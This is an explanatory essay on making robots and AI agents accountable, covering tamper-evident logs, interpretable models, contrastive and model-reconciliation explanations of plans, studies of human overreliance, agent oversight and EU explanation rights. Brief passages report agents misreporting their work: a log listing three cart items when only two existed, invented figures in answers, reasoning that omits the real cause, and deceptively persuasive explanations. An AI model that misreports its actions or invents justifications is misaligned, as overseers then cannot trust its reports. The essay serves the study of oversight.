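After an accident, the company that runs the robot may have an interest in what the log shows. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, a 2026 paper, compares such a company's log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes for itself. The manufacturer seals a flight recorder and an independent investigator opens it, so investigators don't have to trust the crew. The paper proposes a similar safeguard for agents, in which a secure chip confirms which system wrote the log. According to *AUDITA* (2026), earlier work on an "ethical black box" argued that robots need recorders designed for investigating accidents.

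Fernández-Becerra, González-Sanatamarta and colleagues (2024) built a recorder for a wheeled robot in a simulated hospital, described in *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents*. It stores the robot's position, speed, planned route, camera images and laser readings. To reveal tampering, it links selected messages in a chain,

$$h_i = \text{hash}(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, m_i)$$

where $m_i$ is the current message and $\Vert$ means that the two pieces of data are joined together. Changing one of these messages changes its hash and every later one. The recorder sends the hashes to a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers, so altering the robot's own files wouldn't be enough to hide a change.

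This protection made the recorder lose some messages. It lost more than 30% of the messages from the robot's fastest data streams when it hashed one message in every 10, and less than 5% when it hashed one in every 100. However, the published procedure leaves the messages in between out of the chain, so with the lighter setting someone could alter 99 of every 100 messages without changing any hash.

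The researchers then had a language model, Llama 2, answer questions from a simplified version of the log. In one scenario the robot reached three destinations without trouble. In another it had to go around an obstacle, and in the hardest one an obstacle also blocked the only door to its first destination. The 16 questions included how many destinations the robot had reached and why it had changed its route. The researchers asked each question six times in each scenario, for a total of 288 answers. GPT-4 judged at least 75% of the answers correct in every scenario.

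A protected log didn't prevent wrong answers. Llama 2 sometimes missed that the robot had cancelled a destination, and often gave the wrong starting position, apparently because the search had retrieved the wrong part of the log. Seventeen people rated 48 of the answers, mostly highly, but disagreed about how useful the inaccurate ones were. A current model would probably make fewer of these errors than Llama 2, but an investigator should still check each answer against the log.

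### What happened, and why

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that stops unexpectedly, causing a worker to collide with it. Investigators can't tell why it stopped. A complete, protected log would show what the sensors recorded, when the network gave the command to stop and how fast the robot was moving. It could rule out a brake fault or a command from a person, but it wouldn't show what in the sensor data led the network to give the command.

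A log that includes the agent's thoughts has the same limit. It proves that the model wrote a particular thought before it acted, but the thought may leave out the real cause, as the experiments with planted hints showed. In the case of Smith's 72 eggs, a log might have shown that an earlier grocery order with eggs was in the agent's context, which would make a repeated order a likely explanation. If the log showed no mention of eggs in the context, it would rule that explanation out. In either case, the log would not prove why the model chose four cartons.

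To go further, investigators have to run the agent again. If the log includes everything the model received, they can restore that moment, as MIRAGE-Bench does with its snapshots. They can then remove the old grocery order and see whether the eggs disappear. They would need to repeat the test several times with the same version of the model, which its developer may have withdrawn.

Ordinary software can record why it made a decision. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a laboratory robot whose software decides when an experiment has failed. For each decision, the log includes the type of fault the software identified, how often that fault had occurred before and the error message behind it. The hospital robot's log can also show which part of its navigation program failed when an obstacle blocked the door, because people wrote that program as a set of named steps.

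## Are agents that plan over an explicit model easier to explain?

Some researchers think developers should build whole agents from readable steps, like the hospital robot's navigation program, so that nobody has to reconstruct an explanation afterwards. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known argument for this view, though it is mainly about courts and hospitals.

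### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate model that imitates the original. She argues that the surrogate can't be perfect, because then it could replace the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a judge or doctor can't tell which cases those are.

A simple model that closely imitates a program's outputs may still give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that the formula depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS does too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so the formula could fit well even if COMPAS uses only those two.

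Rudin would rather use a model that people can read. Three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for data like these, where each input already means something to a person. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

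Rudin's argument is strong against surrogate models, but it doesn't rule out every after-the-fact explanation. An explanation such as "the carton was blue" can be true of one decision without reproducing the whole network. Rudin also concedes that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, although she thinks researchers can make vision models somewhat more readable without losing accuracy. A robot's input is pixels rather than facts such as a defendant's age, and three rules can't recognise a cup or follow a spoken request in an unfamiliar kitchen. Even the decision tree that imitated a simulated running robot needed almost 10,000 nodes.

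One compromise is to use neural networks for perception and language, and an explicit planner to choose the actions. The planner uses facts and rules that people can read, and researchers have found several ways to turn these into explanations.

### Forcing the alternative into the plan

People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation compares the agent's choice with that alternative. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, propose a simple way to produce one. The software adds the alternative to the planning problem as a requirement, plans again and compares the new plan with the original.

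They tried this on a problem in which two rovers collect rock, soil and a photograph. In the original plan, which took 53 units of time, Rover 0 sampled the rock. To explain why Rover 1 didn't sample it, they removed Rover 0's sampling action and ran the planner again. The new plan took 63 units, so the answer is that the alternative is slower.

The new plan also left Rover 0 idle. When the researchers required the planner to use Rover 0, it added a pointless trip, and the plan still took 63 units. When they required Rover 0 to achieve one of the goals without sampling the rock, the planner found no plan. The comparisons showed that the alternatives were worse, but a person still had to work out why from the problem file. Rover 0 couldn't reach the soil, and only Rover 1 carried the right camera.

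A comparison of this kind justifies the plan by showing that it is at least as good as the alternative. It also explains the plan if the planner always finds the best one, because the difference in quality is then the reason it chose one over the other. But many planners stop at the first plan they find, and may never have evaluated the alternative until someone asked about it.

An explicit model can also show why an agent has to change its plan. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that detected, at time 215, that two points on its map were not connected. Its software kept a list of the facts the plan relied on, and a movement scheduled for time 401 needed that connection. The software could therefore identify the missing connection as the reason for replanning long before the movement was due.

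### Correcting the person's picture of the world

Suppose a hospital robot takes a corridor of length 10. A nurse believes a shorter corridor, of length 6, is open, but builders have blocked it. If she asks why the robot didn't use it, the software can require the plan to include that corridor. The planner then fails because the robot can enter only clear corridors.

The nurse had to suggest the short corridor herself. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, instead have the robot work out what she has wrong. They assume that the robot has its own model of the world, $M^R$, and a copy of hers, $M^H$, both written in PDDL. An explanation is a set of corrections $\mathcal{E}$ that changes her model into $\hat{M}$, and every correction must agree with the robot's model. The explanation is complete if

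$$C(\pi^*, \hat{M}) = C^*_{\hat{M}}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the robot's plan, $C(\pi^*, \hat{M})$ is what that plan costs in the corrected model, and $C^*_{\hat{M}}$ is the cost of the best plan in that model. The researchers look for the smallest complete explanation.

In the nurse's model, the robot's route takes 10 units of time and the fastest route takes 6, so the robot seems to be wasting time. Telling her that the short corridor is blocked fully explains the robot's choice, because the fastest route in her model then also takes 10 units.

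The smallest explanation can leave out something that matters later. For example, the nurse might wrongly think that a third corridor, with a cost of 8, is locked. It is unlocked, but its floor is wet and the robot can't cross it. The robot doesn't need to mention this corridor, because she already thinks it is unusable. If a colleague then tells her that the door is unlocked, the robot's route looks wasteful again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that stays complete whatever else the person learns from the robot's model. Here, it would include the wet floor.

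The method can correct beliefs about the robot as well as its surroundings. Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. To someone who doesn't know this, tucking the arm looks like a wasted step. The smallest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. This explanation leaves out the crouching because Fetch crouches automatically when it tucks its arm.

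The two main assumptions are demanding. The robot needs an accurate model of the person's beliefs, and the person must be able to find the best plan from those beliefs. The researchers acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn this model. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) adds that there may be several smallest explanations, and that users prefer some to others even when they are formally equivalent.

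Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people explain plans in this way, in a second paper with the main title *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the study, 22 students explained a route through a disaster site to a teammate, marking corrections on the teammate's outdated map. Most of those who weren't asked to be brief marked every difference. Most of those asked to give as little information as possible gave the smallest complete explanation. Both groups were more convinced that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many of the students who weren't asked to be brief also wrote extra notes. Correcting someone's map seems to be an important part of explaining a route, but perhaps not all of it.

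### Reading the reasons from the program

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces the idea behind these agents to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described people as planning agents. Programmers turned his terms into data structures. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are what it wants, and intentions are what it has committed to doing. The program uses these structures to choose each action, so software can explain an action by looking up the ones used to choose it.

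Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives the example of an agent that wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, better coffee from its colleague Ann's office if she is there, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks why it fetched the card, the software goes up the agent's tree of goals and finds six reasons:

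- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the person asks why the agent didn't borrow a colleague's card, the software keeps only the reasons that distinguish the two options. The two reasons left are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

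The beliefs in such an explanation are faithful even when they are false. If Ann was in her office all along, the explanation shows which belief to correct. The preferences are less certain, because Winikoff's method infers some of them from the agent's choice. If the agent could have gone to the shop but went to the kitchen, the explanation will include a preference for kitchen coffee, which would be wrong if the program had picked at random. Programmers can avoid this problem by specifying how much the agent values each option.

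### When a language model writes the planner's model

People usually have to write these goals, rules and starting facts by hand, and language models could save much of that work. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) gave models plain descriptions of 106 problems in four domains. Each model wrote the PDDL, using tools to check its syntax and try out plans, and a classical planner then produced a final plan. The researchers ran that plan in a simulator whose rules the model had never seen. The table shows the results for four of the models.

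| Model | Plan worked | Planner found a plan, but it failed | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 95 | 9 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 31 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56 | 21 | 29 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 11 | 49 | 46 |

DeepSeek's 95 successes (89.6%) compare well with the 79 it achieved when it wrote plans directly. But about one in 11 of the plans based on its PDDL failed in the simulator, and so did about a third of Gemma's. In one domain, where a robot sorts rings onto pegs, models often wrote rules that let the robot take a ring from underneath another. A plan that did this was valid under the written rules but physically impossible. (Another language model translated the plans into the simulator's commands and made mistakes about 2% of the time, so it may have caused a few of the failures.)

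An error of this kind also makes the explanation wrong. Suppose a notice closes the short corridor to visitors, and a language model records the corridor as blocked. The planner correctly proves that the long corridor is the best route available in this inaccurate model of the hospital. The robot then tells the nurse that the short corridor is blocked, which is faithful to the planner's reasoning but false.

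The best models now make fewer of these errors on simple problems. Rosa and colleagues could reliably check whether a file had the right meaning in three standard domains, including Blocksworld. After repairs, all of Claude Opus 4.7's files in these domains were correct, as were 93–100% of GPT-5.5's, depending on the set-up. In 2024, about a quarter of GPT-4o's files were correct on a similar test. But the descriptions given to the models were formal and already close to PDDL, unlike most people's requests.

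Problems that involve time or quantities are less settled. GPT-5.5's files passed all the automatic checks 98% of the time but matched the reference file only 7% of the time without a worked example, though many of the mismatches may be harmless. The researchers also reviewed 24 judgements by an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, about whether a file fitted its description. They agreed with only 13. The model had accepted three files that misdescribed the task and rejected eight accurate ones.

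Some requests have no correct translation because the domain can't express them. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) reports that models wrote goals for such requests anyway when prompts included very long problem files. Short descriptions of large problems are also hard to translate, because one sentence can stand for hundreds of facts. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) finds that models do worse on these descriptions, and that results improve when the model writes a short program to generate the facts.

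### When a language model voices the explanation

In other hybrids, the planner works out the answer and a language model handles the conversation. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, built one for planning a family's afternoon. The language model translates a parent's question into a formal query for the planner. If the parent can't both cook dinner and take the children to a match, the planner identifies those two goals as a conflict. The language model then puts the result into words, such as "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

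They tested it with 131 people, who had 15 minutes to choose among 19 goals worth different numbers of points. Half used a language model that let them ask questions in their own words, and half chose questions from a fixed list and received answers from templates. The language model didn't significantly improve people's plans, which scored an average of 20.8 with it and 20.5 with the templates, out of a possible 27. People still rated the language model's version as significantly more helpful.

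The model translated 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly, and most of its mistakes only led to further clarification. The researchers did not measure whether it worded the answers accurately, and a language model can change the meaning of a correct result. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) prompts a language model to make a robot's explanation shorter and simpler while keeping its meaning, but a prompt can't guarantee that the meaning stays the same.

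Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, measured the accuracy of an assistant that answers scientists' questions about a simulated Moon rover, which has to drill at three sites within 24 hours. The assistant can look up mission documents and rerun the planner under different conditions. With GPT-5.4 as the language model, 90.9% of its answers were faithful to the planner's results and the documents, compared with 26.7% without tools, documents or special instructions.

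The assistant called all the right tools with the right settings in only 46.8% of cases. Other tools sometimes gave the right answer, but an assistant can also report faithfully on a run that doesn't answer the question. The assistant was reliable on simple facts, such as how long the mission would take, and less consistent in explaining why the route went a certain way. When users asked in different words how the planner weighed the amount of ice against uncertainty about it, the assistant sometimes gave the correct formula and sometimes wrongly described uncertainty as a tiebreaker. The planner had a definite rule, but the documents didn't always describe it, so the assistant supplied its own explanation.

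The assistant scored 65.3% for faithfulness with Claude Opus 4.8. That figure is weak evidence, because GPT-5.4, which judged the answers, agreed with human labels only half the time. But the researchers also found invented details in Opus's answers. When asked how much spare time the plan left, it added that one part of the route accounted for 1.4 hours, a number no tool had supplied.

Templates avoid this risk. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) discusses robots controlled by behaviour trees, which are hand-built arrangements of conditions and actions. It notes that a language model's account is not guaranteed to match the tree's reasoning. It also cites a user study in which people found such accounts less understandable and less trustworthy than templates. That result differs from the ratings in the family-planning study, so the benefit of conversation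 probably depends on the system and the task.

### How far the approach reaches

Contrastive explanation can work for planners that deal with continuous movement and chance, although Ho and colleagues argue that existing methods for explaining plans need discrete, labelled actions and don't transfer to such planners. When they forced their own planner to visit the sites in a different order, the mission took 24.45 hours instead of 20.15 and missed the deadline, which is a good answer to "why not that order?" *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to plans in which some quantities change continuously. Chance makes the comparison harder, because one run of each plan is not enough. Ho and colleagues simulated their original plan 200 times to estimate that it would finish on time in 99.5% of cases.

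Model reconciliation is harder to extend, because the robot also needs a model of each person it works with. A warehouse with fixed routes and trained staff might justify the effort. In a home, someone would have to keep describing new objects, new rules and what each visitor believes.

There is also little evidence that people benefit from these explanations. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive explanations and trusted the agent more after reading them. But giving an explanation was not clearly better than giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse. The explanations were faithful, since they came from the agent's actual data structures, so faithfulness alone doesn't make an explanation useful.

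An explicit planner also can't explain why the perception networks around it produce the outputs they do. If a vision model mistakes a curtain for a wall, the planner will treat the short corridor as blocked, and the explanation for its route will be that the corridor is blocked. The nurse can check this by looking down the corridor, which she couldn't do with a list of activations. But she still won't know why the vision model mistook the curtain for a wall, or whether it will make the same mistake at the next curtain.

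## Do explanations help the people who live and work with agents?

A nurse who is told that the robot took the long route because the short corridor was blocked can predict that it will do the same tonight and decide whether to rely on it for an urgent delivery. If the robot's cameras registered a curtain as an obstacle, she can correct the error by drawing the curtain back. If medicine arrived late, the patient's family can contest the robot's decision by showing that the corridor was open.

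An explanation can serve one of these aims and fail at another. Explanations based on a decision tree helped students predict a simulated rescue agent's moves, and a language model's account of itself helps other models predict what it will do. But someone who correctly predicts that a robot will take a tray to bed four may not know that the tray belongs at bed six. Most experiments with people have therefore tested reliance, meaning whether people accept an AI's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

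### Explanations that mostly persuade

Early studies found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice, but in those studies the AI was much better at the task than the people were. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done even better by copying all its answers.

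Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, so that people would gain little by just copying the AI. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some people saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that most influenced the AI.

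On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was right, so the gains on its correct answers and the losses on its mistakes roughly cancelled out. The book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations did help people when the AI was wrong. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve on the automatic ones, so poor explanations were probably not the only problem.

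The explanations that language models write are far more fluent than highlighted words. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. The participants were in five groups of 25, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

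| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning and one-sided arguments both persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right, but their figures support this only for one-sided arguments. The model's reasoning led people to accept more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones, which is an improvement. Presenting arguments on both sides looks best for catching errors, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

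The last column gives people's ratings of how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 had written lowest and the one-sided arguments highest, even though those arguments came from a different model that had no part in producing the answer. People's feeling that they understand is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

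Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations could be more persuasive than accurate ones or no explanation.

### Making mistakes cheap to spot

Overreliance, or accepting a system's output when it is wrong, may be a reasonable response to how much work checking takes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain. In a simple version of this reasoning, if the AI is wrong with probability $q$, a right answer is worth $B$ and checking costs $c$, then checking is worthwhile when

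$$qB > c$$

If an AI is wrong one time in five, checking its answer is worth up to 10 cents' worth of effort when a right answer earns 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent's worth when it earns 1 cent. An explanation should help if it greatly reduces $c$, the effort of checking.

They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people, the software also highlighted a path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could see the mistake.

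The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 squares wide), but not clearly in smaller ones. In the smallest, people could easily find the exit themselves, so the path saved them little effort. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but did not help in any of the mazes, presumably because they took a lot of effort to follow. When the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Raising the reward for each maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

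The path worked because it gave people a justification they could check. It couldn't have been a faithful account of how the AI chose the exit, because there was no real AI. Similarly, a checking program such as VAL can check a plan without needing to know how it was chosen. Some of an agent's statements can also be checked easily. A nurse can confirm "The short corridor is blocked" with a glance, but has nothing to look at to check "I judged this delivery to be less urgent."

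### Overseeing an agent at work

An agent's work takes a lot of effort to check because agents often carry out dozens of steps before handing over the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent, which they could question about its code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

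Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost 11 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and about 6 on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did.

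An obvious failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task where the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This suggests, though from small numbers, that an agent that is usually right may be harder to supervise than one that often fails visibly.

People can miss an agent's mistakes even when they have a record of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent browses the web and lists its actions. In the first study, people working with the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and they got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, one person read in the log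 that the agent had put three items in a food order and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Software that makes its own receipt for each tool call is meant to catch this kind of false entry.

The researchers then designed a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but barely improved their accuracy. People who missed an error with the new display were more confident in the agent than those who used the old one. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The study had so few people that the sizes of these effects are uncertain. However, people who used other explanations to guess Ms. Pac-Man's goal were also more confident but similarly accurate.

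Giving people control over an agent can help them correct it without helping them judge when to trust it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some people could edit the plan, some could correct individual steps, some could do both and the rest could do neither.

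Three of the six plans were flawed, but most people trusted the flawed ones anyway. Depending on the task and the group, people's trust matched the quality of a flawed plan only 3% to 27% of the time. Letting people edit the plans didn't reliably help, and their edits made the perfect plans slightly worse. However, in one task where the plan was fine but the agent tended to choose the wrong itinerary, letting people correct the steps raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

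*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with a classical planner on problems written in PDDL. The language model's explanations made people better at judging whether its plans were correct but had little effect on how much they trusted it, so measuring trust alone would have missed the benefit.

### People who never chose the robot

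In all these experiments, people knew they were working with an AI and had been told what the task was. A visitor who meets a robot in a hospital corridor may not know what it is for or whom to ask. The visitor can't see the log and may not speak the language the robot uses.

The robot can still inform such people through the way it moves. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) distinguish between predictable and legible movement. Predictable movement is what someone would expect if they already knew the robot's goal, while legible movement helps someone work out the goal. If a robot is approaching two doors that are side by side, a nurse who knows that it is going to the left-hand door would expect it to take the shortest path. If it instead swings left early, a visitor can tell which door it is heading for and step out of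 the way.

People also tend to assume that robots have thoughts and intentions, which can lead them to overestimate what a robot can do. Mazzola and colleagues call for robots whose behaviour and explanations encourage only as much trust as their abilities deserve. They argue for this rather than show it experimentally, but the gap between what people assume and what robots can do is real. Some robot arms still reach for a bottle after someone has taken it away. If such a robot spoke using a language model, it would sound as though it understood its surroundings, but the network moving its arm would be no more capable.

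The timing of an explanation matters as much as its content. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) classifies explanations by whether they are given (at time $t_E$) before, during or after the event they explain (at time $t_X$). If a robot tells a nurse where it is taking a tray before it sets off ($t_E < t_X$), she can stop it. An explanation after a mistake ($t_E > t_X$) can help her complain about it or prevent the next one, but it comes too late to protect the patient from the first.

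Constant explanations would be tiresome, so researchers have asked when people want them. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), 33 people looked at a picture of a kitchen robot, read about things it did and said whether they wanted an explanation. They were more likely to want one when the behaviour surprised them, and they preferred short explanations that gave the robot's intention and the relevant circumstances. These findings are a sensible guide for designers, but surprise will not prompt anyone to question a mistake that looks normal, such as a robot taking a tray to the wrong bed.

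Some people rely mainly on explanations to know what is ahead. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) describes a robotic guide dog that uses a language model to explain its movements in at most 50 tokens, or a few dozen words. The study compares explanations that mention only obstacles with ones that also mention turns and the end of the path. Participants rate how good the explanations are and how much they trust the robot. People often trust fluent explanations that are wrong, so these ratings can't show whether someone would notice if the robot had missed an obstacle.

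### Fitting the explanation to the listener

A robot that explains itself to a whole ward has to allow for differences in what people know. Gebellí, Hriscu and colleagues, in *Personalised Explainable Robots Using LLMs*, built a system for a robot that patrols a hospital's geriatric unit and alerts nurses if, for example, a frail patient is standing alone. When a nurse asks a question, the system works in three stages:

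1. A language model summarises the robot's log for the past five minutes and identifies the topic of the question.
2. The software looks up the rules that the developers wrote for the robot's behaviour on that topic.
3. A language model reviews the nurse's past questions and alarms, estimates what the nurse already knows, and adjusts the answer.

A nurse who had never used the system got a long explanation of why the robot had missed a standing patient. One who had used it all week got a short answer to a question about a closed door. Another regular user, back from a month's holiday, got a detailed answer again, which referred to earlier conversations.

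This is a looser version of model reconciliation. Nobody has to write down each nurse's beliefs in PDDL, but the explanation is no longer guaranteed to be complete. The explanations are based on the robot's actual, readable rules, which are a better basis than a language model's guess. But the researchers simulated the questions using two months of real logs, so the examples show that the system can adapt its answers but don't show that nurses understand them better.

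Answers took four to five seconds, which is fine for discussing a missed alarm but too slow for stopping a tray. Gebellí and colleagues also raise the problem of explaining things to groups. If the robot explains something to Alice while Bob is nearby, it should take into account that Bob has heard it too.

### What the law requires

IEEE 7001, a voluntary engineering standard from 2021, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, from 0 (none) to 5. It has separate scales for users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. For users, level 1 is roughly a manual and level 2 is interactive training. At level 3, a user can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 is a continuous explanation that adapts to the user.

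European law gives people enforceable rights only over certain automated decisions. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU's top court interpreted Article 22 broadly in 2023, holding that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it.

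The leading case on what the information must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she had to be able to understand the decision and challenge it. The Court suggested telling her how different data would have changed the result. A company that says the information includes trade secrets must give that information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

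*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. A person can ask the organisation that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if a human made the final decision based on the system's output.

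But Article 86 covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, credit and public benefits, and it excludes critical infrastructure. Most robots in shared spaces fall outside that list. A robot whose AI is a safety component of a machine can be high-risk under another part of the Act, but Article 86 does not cover it. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal purposes, so a neighbour hurt by someone's household robot could not use Article 86 to demand an explanation from its owner.

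It is also unclear when the right takes effect. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus, published that July, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter that kept the original date, so the right appears to be in force already. However, an organisation could argue that it has no high-risk systems until the classification rules apply, so the right may have little effect before then.

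### Could an agent's operator comply?

Suppose a city council uses an LLM planner to handle applications for a hardship payment, and the planner refuses one. The agent's chain of thought would be a risky basis for the explanation, because the applicant is entitled to know the principles actually applied and a chain of thought can leave out the factor that decided the case. A list of Shapley values might identify the data that mattered, but few applicants could use it to challenge the decision, and features inside the network would mean even less to them.

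A log and some reruns would help the applicant more. The log might show that the agent recorded a monthly income of €2,400. Staff could then run the agent 20 times with that figure and 20 times with €2,000. If it refused every time at €2,400 and approved 19 times at €2,000, the council could tell the applicant that income had decided the case and roughly how much difference it made. The applicant might reply that a one-off bonus had inflated that month's pay. This kind of explanation is close to what the Court suggested, and it requires no access to the network's internals.

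Compliance would be easier still if the council used a language model only to read the forms and made the decision with a readable set of rules. Those rules would be the principles applied, and the log would record which facts the software fed into them, so the applicant could check those facts for errors.

Either approach could probably satisfy both laws, though the Court was considering a credit score, not an agent that takes many steps. The reruns show that income mattered, but they don't rule out other factors. If the agent also treated some surnames or addresses differently, staff would find out only if they thought to change those too.

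An applicant can't easily tell from a well-written letter whether anyone ran these tests. A regulator would need to see the log and the rerun results as well as the letter.
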